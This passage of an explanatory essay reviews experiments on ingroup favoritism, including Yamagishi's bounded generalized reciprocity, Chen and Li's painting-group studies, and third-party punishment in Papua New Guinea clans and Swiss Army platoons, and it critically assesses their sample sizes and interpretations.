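Most participants did not punish anyone, even when it was cheap. Those facing an outgroup member were more willing to punish at every price. The control figures fluctuate because only about 22 people made each decision.

Greater goodwill toward the ingroup could explain the leniency toward its members, even if people don't forgive their own group more readily. Punishing Anna changes how much each player has, and participants with the estimated weights would care about that even if they felt no anger. At a cost of 50 tokens, punishing her lowers Ben's satisfaction by about 116 units if she is in his group and 31 if she is not. It would therefore take much less anger to make him punish an outsider.

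### A bonus or a penalty?

Vyas and colleagues found a bonus for the ingroup, but Chen and Li's estimates show mainly a penalty for the outgroup. The charity weight is 0.047 above the control group's for ingroup members and 0.104 below it for outgroup members, so the penalty makes up about two-thirds of the gap between them. Envy has a similar pattern.

Participants also chose the option with the larger combined payment more often with an ingroup partner (65.6% of decisions) than in the control group (60.6%) or with an outgroup partner (52.0%).

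The control group is a flawed baseline, though. Its members did not do the painting, chat or token-division tasks, so the partner's label was not the only difference between them and the other participants. People who have just taken part in a group exercise may be less generous to any stranger. People who decide for both ingroup and outgroup partners may also exaggerate the contrast between them. Participants in Vyas and colleagues' experiment met all three kinds of partner, which avoids the first problem but not the second.

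If the penalty is real, dividing people into groups can make them worse off overall. Chen and Li suggest that firms could use group identity to make employees more helpful, and ingroup pairs did have higher expected earnings than outgroup pairs. But the average for the two kinds of pair was about 996 tokens, slightly less than the 1,006 for control pairs. On these figures, creating groups would raise earnings only if people mostly dealt with their own group.

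### Which parts of the procedure mattered

The groups in the Original treatment were not strictly minimal by Chen and Li's own criteria, because their members could chat. The two-person games also departed from the criteria in every treatment, because the decider's own interests were at stake. Chen and Li did this deliberately, to see what people would give up.

Chen and Li compared the treatments and concluded that putting people into categories is enough to create group effects, though these effects may differ between games. The chat made participants feel significantly more attached to their group but did not significantly change their behavior in most games.

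The second part of this conclusion is weaker than the first. Only 64 people were in the NoChat treatment and only 32 in NoHelp, which left out both the chat and the division of tokens, so the comparison could miss a moderate effect of the chat. The main estimates appear to come from the Original treatment alone, because they are based on 1,896 decisions, exactly eight for each of the 237 participants whose data Chen and Li used from that treatment. They therefore describe people who had just been able to help each other with a paid task. The chat gave them some reason to expect good treatment from their group, so bounded generalized reciprocity could explain part of the effect.

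Goette, Huffman and Meier nevertheless count the study among minimal-group experiments. They value such groups because random assignment isolates the effect of membership itself, which is hard to do in experiments with ethnic groups or clans. Only the two random treatments, with 96 people in total, fully have this advantage. In the other treatments, people who liked Klee may also have been similar in other ways.

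Earlier experiments give more reason to suspect that interaction matters. Chen and Li cite work by Charness, Luca Rigotti and Aldo Rustichini, who found no difference in cooperation between ingroup and outgroup partners when groups were close to minimal, but found one when groups were more salient. Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman found that merely being on a team was not enough to overcome self-interest, but solving problems together increased cooperation. Both studies used games in which a player's best choice may depend on what the player expects others to do, so they do not directly contradict Chen and Li's results from dictator games.

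### Later tests with money at stake

A model of preferences is useful only if the weights stay reasonably stable from one choice to the next. Guala and Filippin tested this in *The Effect of Group Identity on Distributive Choice* with 44 dictator games with fixed options. The games covered cases that Chen and Li had left out, such as giving up €4 so that another person gets €2. To create groups, they had some participants do a memory task together, while others did it alone. Each participant could study a poem and then earn €3 for reproducing a line correctly.

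The group effect was modest and appeared only in some types of game. Guala and Filippin then added two options to each choice that nobody should want, because each was €2 worse for both people than one of the originals. For example, someone choosing between €10 each and €8 for themselves with €11 for the other person could now also choose €8 each, or €6 and €9. The group effect then changed radically or disappeared, which should not happen if people act on stable preferences. Guala and Filippin conclude that group membership works more like a rule of thumb, which people readily drop when another rule seems to fit the situation better.

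The modest effect does little damage to Chen and Li's findings because Guala and Filippin had no outgroup partners. They compared ingroup partners with partners in sessions without groups, and that difference is also small in Chen and Li's data, where most of the gap comes from how people treat outsiders. The disappearance of the effect is harder to reconcile with Chen and Li's results, and is a good reason not to treat numbers such as 0.474 as fixed measures of how much people value their group.

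Houf and Schwieren (2026), in *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy*, used Chen and Li's painting procedure but replaced the chat with a group task that allowed no communication. Their 376 participants allocated coins worth 10 cents between other people, so favoritism cost the decider no money. For each coin, a participant silently picked one of two recipients, then rolled a die to determine whether that person or the other got the coin. Nobody else could see the pick or the roll, so participants could cheat for their own group undetected. If they were honest, each recipient would get about 15 coins over 30 rounds.

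Participants cheated, but not by much. In the treatment that kept the same two recipients throughout, the ingroup member received 3.8% more than expected in the first 30 rounds (about half a coin) and 7.8% more in the next 30 (slightly more than one coin). Only the second figure was statistically significant, but the combined first-round data from all five treatments with the same initial setup showed clear favoritism. The privacy makes it unlikely that participants were simply trying to please the experimenters. However, the ingroup member also shared the participant's university and session, while the outgroup member shared neither, so the bonus cannot be attributed to the paintings alone.

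Houf and Schwieren also tested the effect of the paintings separately by adding a third recipient who shared the participant's choice of artist but attended another university and another session. This recipient received about 10.5% fewer coins than the rule required, much like an outgroup member. Sharing a taste in paintings did not help someone competing with a recipient who had more in common with the participant, though it may still matter when it is the only thing that distinguishes two strangers.

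Movahedi (2020) let participants choose whether to learn their partner's group. Those who chose not to were more likely to reward their partners and less likely to punish them. Because participants made this choice themselves, it is unclear whether not knowing makes people kinder or whether kinder people are less interested in groups.

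## Yamagishi: does favoritism survive when nothing can be expected in return?

Most of Chen and Li's participants could chat with their group before playing, which gave them some reason to expect good treatment from its members. Tajfel's boys had no such contact, but they did depend on each other for money. Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues in Japan thought this dependence alone might explain why the boys favored their own group.

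### How the boys depended on each other

Suppose there are eight boys, four in each group, and each earns the points that the others give him. A fair boy gives everyone else 10 points. A boy who favors his group gives 12 to each fellow member and 8 to each outsider. A boy's own earnings are then:

| | Other group is fair | Other group favors its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fellow members are fair | 70 | 62 |
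| Fellow members favor their own | 76 | 68 |

Whatever the other group does, he earns 6 points more if his fellow members favor the group. His own choices don't affect his earnings, because he cannot give himself points and nobody will see his booklet before filling in their own. But he could easily feel that he was doing his part in an arrangement that would benefit him in return.

Karp, Jin and colleagues (1993), in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, called this a "quasi-strategy" because it only appears to serve a person's self-interest, and the experiment's design misleads people into thinking it can work. To test the idea, they paid allocators a fixed sum regardless of anyone else's choices. Social identity theory predicts that favoritism will continue under these conditions, since allocators can still put their own group ahead, but the bias disappeared.

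This result is awkward for social identity theory, but self-interest does not explain the boys' choices very well either. A boy who hopes that his fellow members will give him as many points as possible should follow the same rule and give them as many as possible. In the matrix described earlier, he should choose 19/25, but the boys leaned toward 7/1. The children in Turner and Brown's experiment even gave up money of their own for a larger lead. So people may need some hope of a return before they favor their group at all, but that hope doesn't explain why they would sacrifice the group's earnings to stay ahead.

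### Bounded generalized reciprocity

Yamagishi and his colleagues developed the idea into a general theory, bounded generalized reciprocity. It starts from an old puzzle about why anyone helps a stranger they will never meet again. Suppose Anna can give up 1 unit to give Ben something worth 3 units to him. Ben will never repay her. But if other people hear what she did, and help only those who help others, one of them may later give her something worth 3 units to her. Helping Ben is then worthwhile for Anna if the chance of this is greater than one in three.

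Such a system works only if people know how others have behaved. Mifune, Hashimoto and Yamagishi (2010), in *Altruism toward in-group members as a reputation mechanism*, point out that the main models of indirect reciprocity all assume this knowledge, though they differ in how much people need. In the simplest, people need to know only whether Anna helped the last person she met. In others, they must also know how that person had treated somebody else, since refusing to help a selfish person may be excusable.

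Such news spreads more easily within a group. A stranger who sees Anna refuse to help is unlikely to tell anyone Anna will deal with later, but a neighbor may well do so. If helping a fellow member earns her a return half the time, and helping an outsider only a tenth of the time, then on average she gains 0.5 units by helping the member (0.5 × 3 − 1) and loses 0.7 by helping the outsider (0.1 × 3 − 1). Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, studied this mechanism in a mathematical model. Ingroup favoritism does not easily survive in models of evolving cooperation, but they found that it is more likely to survive when group members share information about other people's reputations.

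According to Yamagishi and his colleagues, people use a rule of thumb, the group heuristic, instead of working out these odds each time they meet someone. They assume that help given within the group will come back from somewhere within it, and treat its members accordingly. This can make them slightly too generous in private, but such mistakes are mostly small compared with the damage that selfishness at the wrong moment may do to their reputation. Suppose Anna can save 1 unit by being selfish, but will lose 20 units of future help if her group finds out. She does better to be generous whenever the risk of discovery is above 5%.

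People who follow this rule expect fellow members to treat them well, and they care more about how they appear to fellow members than to outsiders. They apply the rule even to a group that an experimenter created ten minutes ago, because it is a default and they have no particular reason to suspend it. They should abandon it only when it obviously cannot work in their situation.

Favoritism is therefore a side effect of cooperation within groups and doesn't require a wish to feel superior to anybody. De Dreu, Gross and Romano (2023), in *Group formation and the evolution of human social organization*, build on the theory to argue that identification with a group is more likely a consequence of cooperating with its members than a cause. They reason that strangers cannot identify with a group that does not exist yet, so something else must have brought them together.

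### When the recipient does not know the giver's group

Bounded generalized reciprocity and social identity theory both predict favoritism when two players know each other's group, but their predictions differ when only the giver knows. Yamagishi and Mifune (2008) tested these predictions in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?* They divided participants into minimal groups and had them play a dictator game with a recipient from their own group or the other one. Some givers played under common knowledge of group membership, and others under one-sided knowledge, in which they knew that the recipient did not know their group.

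The rival they tested was the fear-greed model, a version of social identity theory that Brent Simpson proposed in 2006. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, Anna has two reasons to keep her $10. One is greed, because if Ben sends his, she ends up with $30 instead of $20. The other is fear, because if she sends hers and Ben keeps his, she ends up with nothing. Simpson argued that sharing a group with Ben makes Anna less greedy but no less afraid. A dictator has nothing to fear, because the recipient can't do anything, so the reduction in greed should be visible on its own, whether or not the recipient knows which group each person belongs to.

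| | Common knowledge | One-sided knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear-greed model | Favoritism | Favoritism |
| Bounded generalized reciprocity | Favoritism | No favoritism |
| What participants did | Favoritism | No favoritism |

The result matches bounded generalized reciprocity in both columns. It is surprising on almost any other view, because a giver under one-sided knowledge still knows that the recipient is a fellow member. If people gave more to fellow members simply because they cared more about them, what the recipient knew would not matter.

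Mifune and colleagues list nine further studies with similar results in prisoner's dilemmas and trust games. Yamagishi was an author of eight of them, so the record of replication across games is respectable but not very independent.

### Painted eyes

If favoritism under common knowledge comes from a concern for reputation, then a hint that someone is watching might restore it under one-sided knowledge. In their first experiment, Mifune and colleagues tested this with 84 first-year students at Hokkaido University, who sat in private cubicles. Their computers displayed a pair of eyes in the style of a kabuki actor's makeup, taken from a Tokyo crime-prevention poster. To call the experimenter, participants had to click a button just below the eyes.

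The students chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky in 28 pairs, and the researchers formed two groups from their preferences. Each allocator then received 900 yen (about $8) and decided how to share it with one recipient:

| Allocator keeps | Recipient gets |
| --- | --- |
| 800 yen | 100 yen |
| 600 yen | 300 yen |
| 450 yen | 450 yen |

Allocators knew that the recipient would not learn which group they belonged to. They also put their decisions in envelopes for a second experimenter, who never met them, so neither experimenter could tell who had made which choice. Across the paper's two experiments, participants favored their own group only when the eyes were on the screen.

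A picture cannot affect anyone's reputation, so this favoritism was not a sensible attempt to gain anything. Mifune and colleagues regard that as support for their theory that people respond automatically to cues that somebody is watching. But the experiment was small. Only about half of the 84 students were allocators, and each made a single decision, so about 21 people faced each kind of recipient. Two groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d is at least about 0.86, which is a very large effect for this kind of experiment.

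Small samples are a problem for the whole line of argument, because it depends on finding *no* favoritism under one-sided knowledge. If the true effect were d = 0.19, a design like this one would need about 435 people in each condition to have the same chance of detecting it. Most laboratory experiments have far fewer, so they could not reliably distinguish slight favoritism from none.

### Who shows it, and whom they expect to work with

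In *A test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear of negative evaluation*, Mifune and Yamagishi (2015) had 92 non-student adults play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with a partner from each of two minimal groups. Participants favored the ingroup partner only under common knowledge, and those who were more afraid of making a bad impression favored that partner more. This is what we would expect if people favor their ingroup partly to protect their reputations.

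Kajiwara, Myowa and Mifune (2022), in *Trait Negative Reputational Concerns Among In-Group Members and In-Group Favoritism in Minimal Groups*, found a similar pattern among 176 people playing prisoner's dilemmas. Participants who worried more about their reputation among ingroup members showed more favoritism when their reputation was at stake, but not when they were anonymous. Favoritism was also related to fear of a bad reputation among people in general, which fits bounded generalized reciprocity less well because that theory gives special importance to the opinion of one's own group. The games were hypothetical, so nobody had to give up any money.

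A more direct approach is to change people's expectations without changing their group. De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues (2022), in *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict*, describe an experiment by Antonia Misch, Markus Paulus and Yarrow Dunham with children and adults in the United States and Germany. Participants who expected to cooperate with members of the other group showed less bias toward their own minimal group. The same expectation did not reduce bias when the groups were not potential teams. This suggests that people treat minimal groups as a sign of whom they will be working with. A social identity theorist could reply that people who expect to work together begin to see themselves as one larger group, so the manipulation may have changed identities as well as expectations.

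### What the experiments show when pooled

With many small experiments and two theories, it helps to combine the results. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, did so in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. They covered games with minimal groups and with real ones. Their estimates are below, along with the chance that a randomly chosen decision toward an ingroup member is more generous than one toward an outgroup member, assuming that both follow bell curves with the same spread:

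| Type of game | d | Chance that the ingroup decision is more generous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All games | 0.32 | 59% |
| Players do not depend on each other (such as dictator games) | 0.19 | 55% |
| Players depend on each other (such as prisoner's dilemmas) | 0.42 | 62% |

The gap in Vyas and colleagues' dictator game was 48 cents out of €10. In that game, a d of 0.19 would be about 33 cents and a d of 0.42 about 74 cents.

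Three findings from the meta-analysis support bounded generalized reciprocity. Favoritism was about twice as strong when players depended on each other. It was also stronger under common knowledge than under one-sided knowledge, and stronger when players moved at the same time than when one moved after the other. The last result makes sense if people use group membership to guess what a partner will do. Anna needs to guess Ben's move when they choose simultaneously, but not if she has already seen it.

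Balliet, Wu and De Dreu also concluded that people favor their ingroup rather than penalize the outgroup. According to De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues, people are as likely to withhold cooperation from strangers as from outgroup members. This agrees with the ingroup bonus that Vyas and colleagues found, and suggests that the outgroup penalty in Chen and Li's data may be partly due to their unusual control group. It also fits a theory in which people treat their group as a system for exchanging favors, since strangers and outgroup members are equally outside it.

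De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues go further and describe the meta-analysis as difficult to reconcile with the core of social identity theory. That seems too strong. In the meta-analysis, Balliet, Wu and De Dreu interpret the 0.19 as a slight tendency to favor the ingroup based on categories alone. Tajfel and Turner predicted this tendency, though they might have hoped for a larger one.

The larger effect in games like the prisoner's dilemma also does not rule out a preference for the ingroup. If people care slightly more about fellow members and know that others do too, they will expect more cooperation from fellow members. Many people cooperate only when they expect others to, so these expectations can turn a slight preference into a large difference in behavior.

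However, 0.19 doesn't cleanly measure what people do when they can expect nothing in return. In a dictator game with common knowledge, the recipient still knows the giver belongs to the group, so the group heuristic can still operate. Favoritism could therefore be smaller than 0.19 when the recipient doesn't know the giver's group.

### Favoritism in private

In *The influence of social preferences and reputational concerns on intergroup prosocial behaviour*, Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015) varied whether other people could see a participant's decision. Participants could help another person gain something in one study and avoid a loss in a second. They helped more when their decisions were public, so they did care about their reputation. They also helped ingroup members more, but the gap between ingroup and outgroup was not detectably wider in public than in private.

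Bounded generalized reciprocity seems to predict a wider gap between help for ingroup and outgroup members in public, because a good reputation is worth more within one's own group. Everett, Faber and Crockett conclude that people prefer to help ingroup members whether or not it can improve their reputation. The evidence is good but not decisive. Detecting a difference between two gaps takes more data than detecting either gap, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Everett, Faber and Crockett also varied whether others could see the decision, while Yamagishi and Mifune varied whether the recipient knew the giver's group. A person who helps in private may still think the recipient would recognize them as a fellow member.

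The die-rolling experiment by Houf and Schwieren poses a similar difficulty, since participants could not earn a good reputation by cheating for their group in secret. If they had been following a rule of thumb that people drop once they see it is useless, one might expect the favoritism to fade over sixty rounds, but it was, if anything, larger in the second half. However, participants shared a university and a session with the ingroup member, which gave them more reason to expect future dealings than a shared taste for Klee would.

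### The good opinion of outsiders

*Unbounded indirect reciprocity* (2017), by Romano, Balliet and Wu, proposes that people also cooperate to keep a good reputation among outgroup members when they expect to deal with that group again. For example, a shopkeeper who cheats customers from the next town will lose business if they talk to each other. On this view, reputation can raise cooperation with both ingroup and outgroup members, and does not have to produce favoritism.

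Hirotaka Imada, Romano and Mifune have since tried to combine this with Yamagishi's view under the name dynamic indirect reciprocity. They suggest that people may look after their reputation mainly within their own group by default, but extend the same care to outsiders when outsiders' opinions matter. Reputation would then increase favoritism in some settings and reduce it in others. This would help explain why Everett, Faber and Crockett's participants became more helpful to both groups when their decisions were public.

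The revision is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test because either result now fits. If reputation increases help only to the ingroup, that supports the default, and if it increases help to everyone, that supports the extension. The revised theory can fail a test only if researchers specify in advance which cues will move the boundary.

### Reputation, disappointment or habit

Even in the common-knowledge version of the dictator game, givers are anonymous. The recipient learns that a fellow Klee supporter gave 100 yen, but not which one, so nobody can reward or punish that person later. Telling the recipient the giver's group therefore changes how the situation feels without creating a real chance of a return. This change can be described in more than one way.

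Yamagishi and Mifune take common knowledge of group membership as a cue that activates the habit of guarding one's reputation. But a giver might also think that a fellow member expects more from one of their own, and not want to disappoint them. Such a giver would be more generous under common knowledge than under one-sided knowledge, even without any concern for reputation. In their review of the field, Everett and colleagues suggest, relatedly, that people may care about their group's reputation, which they classify as a preference about what others believe. This preference could affect gifts in either direction, because someone who wants outsiders to think well of the Klee group has a reason to be generous to them when they know which group the money came from.

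Researchers could separate some of these motives by asking givers what they think the recipient expects, and by changing those expectations while holding everyone's knowledge of the groups constant. They would also need much larger samples under one-sided knowledge to distinguish no favoritism from a d of about 0.1.

A harder problem is that the two sides' explanations overlap. Everett, Faber and Crockett describe the preference for helping the ingroup as an intuitive social heuristic, and Yamagishi's group heuristic is also intuitive. If a habit began because it brought benefits but persists when it plainly doesn't, it is hard to distinguish from a preference. The remaining test is whether people stop favoring their group once they are convinced that they can get nothing in return. The answer also matters for predicting the behavior of an AI that learned the habit from people but expects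 nothing from them. Yamagishi's experiments suggest that people mostly stop when the recipient cannot recognize them as a fellow member, while the experiments with private decisions suggest that at least some of the favoritism remains.

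## Papua New Guinea and the Swiss Army: punishing norm breakers across group lines

People can also favor their group in how they enforce rules. Chen and Li's participants were more lenient toward fellow members, but they were punishing wrongs done to themselves. An observer with no stake can favor her group either by punishing its offenders less or by protecting its victims. These aims conflict when one member cheats another.

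### Two clans and an observer

The economists Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr separated the two in an experiment published in Nature in 2006. They ran the third-party punishment game in Papua New Guinea with two indigenous groups, the Wolimbkas and the Ngenikas, who were not hostile to each other. The dictator, Anna, received 10 kina, a good day's wages according to *Beware of the Others?* (2006), a blog post about the study. She decided how much to give Ben. The observer, Carla, received 5 kina and could spend up to 2 kina to punish Anna, who lost 3 kina for each one Carla spent.

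Players knew which clan the others came from, but not who they were. Many had little or no schooling, so Bernhard explained the game to each player separately, using coins and cups. Only those who answered her test questions correctly could play. Carla said in advance how she would respond to each amount Anna could give, from 0 to 10 kina. She knew that her decisions could not change what Ben got.

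The threat of punishment was modest. If Anna gave nothing and Carla spent 1 kina to punish her, Anna ended with 7 kina, more than the 5 she would have kept from an equal split. She ended with less than 5 only if Carla spent the full 2 kina, which left Anna with 4.

The players' clans could combine in four ways. An observer who cared only about the offender's clan would punish outsiders more, whoever the victim was. An observer who cared only about the victim's clan would punish more whenever the victim was one of her own:

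| Who is from Carla's clan | If only the offender's clan matters | If only the victim's clan matters | What observers did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna and Ben | Less | More | High |
| Ben only | More | More | Highest |
| Anna only | Less | Less | Much lower |
| Neither | More | Less | Much lower |

In all four combinations, the less Anna gave, the more heavily observers punished her. But they protected victims from their own clan much more than victims from the other clan, whichever clan the offender came from.

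Everett and colleagues took the experiment as initial evidence that people may punish ingroup members less. The results partly support this: when the victim was a fellow clan member, observers punished an outsider more than they punished another member of their clan. But a Wolimbka observer would typically punish a Wolimbka who was stingy toward another Wolimbka much more than a Ngenika who was stingy toward another Ngenika. If observers were mainly lenient toward their ingroup, they would have punished the Ngenika more.

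The results seem to fit the weak sense of parochial altruism much better than the strict one, although Choi and Bowles use these participants as examples of the strict sense. Observers who were hostile to the other clan had a cheap opportunity to hurt it whenever one of its members was stingy, but they made little use of it unless the victim was from their own clan. Hostility may still explain some of the extra punishment for outsiders who shortchanged a clan member.

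### What the dictators expected

Dictators expected observers from their own clan to be lenient, and they broke the sharing norm more often in front of them. They also gave more to recipients from their own clan.

Bernhard and colleagues compared dictators who expected different amounts of punishment to estimate what people would give if they expected none. This voluntary part made up 57% of the average transfer within a clan but only 20% between clans, so fear of punishment seems to explain most of what people gave to outsiders. The estimate assumes that people give more because they expect punishment. But someone who believes strongly in sharing may both give more and expect others to punish stinginess, in which case the calculation overstates the effect of fear.

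Observers were harshest when an outsider had shortchanged a member of their own clan, which is hard to explain if sharing norms exist to help a group cooperate. In that case nobody owes anything to the other clan, and Carla should not expect an outsider to share with Ben. *Beware of the Others?* mentions one possible reason, that a group known for defending its members deters outsiders from harming them. *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment* suggests that an observer who sees an outsider harm a fellow member may punish because she thinks she could be next. Both explanations depend on future encounters, but Carla would never find out who Anna was, so they can explain her behavior only as a habit she brought to the game.

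A simpler explanation is that people have friends and relatives in their own clan. Carla did not know who Ben was, but if he was from her clan, he could have been her cousin.

### Officers whom chance put together

People often choose groups whose members they already like, and members of a clan share much more than a label, which makes the effect of group membership itself hard to isolate. Goette, Huffman and Meier (2006), in *The Impact of Group Membership on Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, avoided this problem by studying new Swiss Army officers, whom the army assigned to platoons at random for a four-week training course. The platoons had a similar mix of people and did not compete with each other.

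Officers spent almost the whole day with their platoon. They also chose to spend more of their free time with its members, although about 80% of them already knew people in other platoons. Random assignment prevented friendships from determining who shared a platoon, but officers still became friends through their platoon, so friendship remained a factor in the experiment.

In the third week, 116 officers played a prisoner's dilemma with 20 points each. Goette and colleagues mailed the payments ten days later, after the course had ended and the officers had dispersed, so nobody could gain a reputation within the platoon.

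| Other player | Officers who cooperated | Cooperation they expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own platoon | 69% | 57% |
| Another platoon | 50% | 41% |

Among officers with the same expectations, their partner's platoon made little further difference to whether they cooperated. This fits Yamagishi's emphasis on expectations better than his emphasis on reputation, unless the officers were guarding their reputation out of habit. However, the officers stated their expectations after playing, and those who had cooperated may have persuaded themselves that the others did too.

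Another 112 officers acted as observers. Each had 70 points and could spend up to 10 of them on punishing one of the two players. Each point spent took 3 points from that player. Observers punished defectors from their own platoon and from other platoons equally, and Goette and colleagues found no sign that they punished outsiders merely for being outsiders. But they punished a defector significantly more when his victim was from their own platoon. The main result from Papua New Guinea therefore also appeared among men who had known each other for three weeks and had not chosen their companions.

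### Three weeks together or a shared digit

The officers had both a common label and real ties to each other. In *The Impact of Social Ties on Group Interactions*, Goette, Huffman and Meier (2012) tried to find out which mattered. They compared the 228 officers in the platoon experiment with 230 others, divided into minimal groups by the last digit of their social security numbers, a digit they knew was random.

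In the prisoner's dilemma, officers cooperated with fellow members more often than with outsiders, by 10 percentage points in the minimal groups and 20 in the platoons. Neither the 10-point gap nor the difference between the two gaps was statistically significant. Officers cooperated with outsiders equally often in both versions, so the larger gap in the platoons came entirely from more cooperation with fellow members.

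Punishment followed a different pattern in each kind of group. These are the approximate changes in the number of points, out of 10, that observers spent on punishing a defector:

| | Platoons | Minimal groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defector is from the observer's group | No change | 1.5 fewer |
| Victim is from the observer's group | 1.4 more | No change |

Observers in platoons protected victims, while observers in minimal groups were lenient to offenders. Goette and colleagues suggest that this difference could reconcile the experiment in Papua New Guinea, where people had real ties to their clan, with Chen and Li's, where they shared little more than a taste in paintings. They describe the clans as punishing ingroup and outgroup offenders equally hard, which ignores the leniency toward clan members described above. The comparison still holds for the larger effect. It is less informative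 about Chen and Li's experiment because the punisher there was always the victim, so Chen and Li could not have found an effect of the victim's group even if there was one.

Goette and colleagues think empathy may explain the difference. People feel the pain of someone close to them more strongly, which would make them angrier at whoever caused it. People also tend to lose empathy for someone who has behaved selfishly, so a friend who cheats may get no special treatment. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure empathy.

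The data were also sparse for such a detailed comparison. On average, only about 30 observers judged each combination of groups, and over half of the punishment decisions were zero. The effect of the offender's group differed between platoons and minimal groups by an amount that would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). For the victim's group, the figure was 8%. I would want a larger replication before relying on the contrast, especially for victims.

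### When cooperators punish their own

Mizuho Shinada, Yamagishi and Yu Ohmura expected people to punish members of their own group more harshly than outsiders. The researchers regard punishment as a kind of cooperation, because the punisher gives something up and everyone in the group benefits if potential cheaters behave better. People who cooperate mainly within their group should therefore also punish mainly within it.

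Shinada, Yamagishi and Ohmura (2004), in *False friends are worse than bitter enemies*, tested this with 87 students at Hokkaido University. Each student believed there were two groups of four, one from their own faculty and one from another. In each group, three traders received 200 yen (about $2) each and gave as much as they liked to the next trader in a ring. The experimenters doubled every gift. After two rounds as a trader, the student became an observer, saw what six traders had given and could pay to punish any of them. A trader lost three yen for each yen the observer spent punishing them.

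The other players did not exist, which allowed the experimenters to decide what each of them gave. One trader, the cheater, gave only 50 yen, and the others gave at least 120. Some students saw a cheater from their own faculty and some saw one from the other faculty. Shinada and colleagues counted the 45 students who had given away all their money in the second round as cooperators. The table has the average share of a student's punishment spending that went to the cheater, with students who punished nobody counted as zero:

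| Observer | Cheater from own faculty | Cheater from other faculty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperators | 50.1% | 25.0% |
| Noncooperators | 22.0% | 45.1% |

If about equal numbers of cooperators and noncooperators saw each kind of cheater, the averages for all students are about 37% and 35%. An experimenter who did not separate the two types would have concluded that the cheater's group made no difference.

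The cooperators may simply have been protecting victims from their own faculty, which would explain why they seem to contradict every finding of leniency toward the ingroup. Gifts never crossed between the faculties, so the cheater and the victim always came from the same faculty, whether it was the punishing student's own or the other one. Observers in Papua New Guinea also punished much more when both players were from their own clan than when neither was. Students who said they would have felt sorry for the victims if they had not punished spent a larger share on punishing the cheater, but only when the cheater was from their own faculty.

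People might punish norm breakers to improve their own group's behavior or to protect victims. The first motive gives them little reason to spend money punishing an outsider who cheats a member of their group, while the second gives them a strong one. Observers in Papua New Guinea punished such outsiders the most, which counts against the idea that people punish mainly to improve their own group's behavior.

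Shinada and colleagues suggest that the noncooperators punished for a different reason, to get ahead of the other faculty, since an observer who spends 10 yen to take 30 from someone gains 20 yen on that person. Among cooperators and noncooperators taken together, observers' anger at a cheater from the other faculty had almost no relation to how much they punished. Shinada (2009), in *Why do third party punish?*, removed the advantage that punishers could gain, and noncooperators then also paid more to punish cheaters from their own group, which is good support for the explanation.

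### Children, and the disagreement about offenders

*Development of in-group favoritism in children's third-party punishment of selfishness* (Jordan, McAuliffe and Warneken, 2014) studied whether children already have these biases. According to Harvard Gazette's *Fighting unfairness* (2014), six-year-olds were more lenient toward selfish members of their own group, and harsher when the selfishness harmed a member of their own group. Eight-year-olds were more impartial, though they too would give something up to punish unfairness.

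A later experiment with 124 children aged 6 to 11, *Children's Group Biases In Third-Party Punishment Are Guided By Norms-Focused Behaviors*, had the opposite result for offenders. These children punished selfishness more when the offender was from their own group, as if they held fellow members to a higher standard. Like Jordan's six-year-olds, they were also more willing to punish selfishness when the victim was from their own group.

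The same split runs through the experiments with adults:

| Experiment | Punishment when the victim is ingroup | Punishment when the offender is ingroup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bernhard and colleagues, clans | Much more | Less, if the victim is ingroup too |
| Goette and colleagues, platoons | More | No difference |
| Goette and colleagues, minimal groups | No difference | Less |
| Jordan and colleagues, six-year-olds | More | Less |
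| *Children's Group Biases In Third-Party Punishment Are Guided By Norms-Focused Behaviors* | More | More |

People protect ingroup victims in four of the five rows, the exception being the row where a digit defined the groups. The offender's group has no consistent effect. Averaging these results would not help much, because a mean near zero could hide real effects in both directions. The meta-analysis *In-group favoritism in cooperation* can't resolve this either, because it pooled decisions to cooperate rather than decisions to punish.

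Certainty about the offender's guilt may explain some of the variation. Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024) note that observers often punish outsiders more harshly, but may punish ingroup members more harshly when their guilt is highly certain. A defector in a prisoner's dilemma may have acted out of fear rather than greed, so an observer can give a fellow member the benefit of the doubt, but a dictator who keeps everything has no such excuse. This would explain why the officers in minimal groups were lenient and Shinada's cooperators were not. It does not explain why officers in platoons, who watched the same ambiguous game, showed no leniency, or why observers in Papua New Guinea showed some leniency toward dictators.

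### Rival groups

The clans were not hostile and the platoons did not compete, so neither experiment reveals much about how people punish a rival. Schiller, Baumgartner and Knoch (2014), in *Intergroup bias in third-party punishment*, recruited 89 students with an interest in football or politics. The students watched prisoner's dilemmas in which the victim always supported their own club or party. The defector supported the same side, supported a rival or had no affiliation. Students had 10 points (about $1) for each decision, and each point they spent cost the defector 3:

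| Defector | Average points spent on punishment |
| --- | --- |
| Own side | 1.99 |
| Unaffiliated | 2.61 |
| Rival side | 3.85 |

Schiller and colleagues told students that the unaffiliated defector belonged to neither side, which makes this person a better baseline than the partner of unknown group in Vyas and colleagues' experiment. Measured against this baseline, two-thirds of the gap in punishment between rivals and fellow supporters is extra punishment for rivals (1.24 points), and one-third is leniency toward fellow supporters (0.62 points).

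Some of that penalty has little to do with enforcing a norm. Even when both players had cooperated, students spent 0.93 points on taking money from a rival, 0.74 more than the 0.19 they spent on an unaffiliated player. Students who expected more satisfaction from punishing rivals tended to penalize them more, while a wish to improve the rivals' future behavior was unrelated to the penalty. Each student judged all three kinds of defector, which may have exaggerated the contrast. The sums were also tiny.

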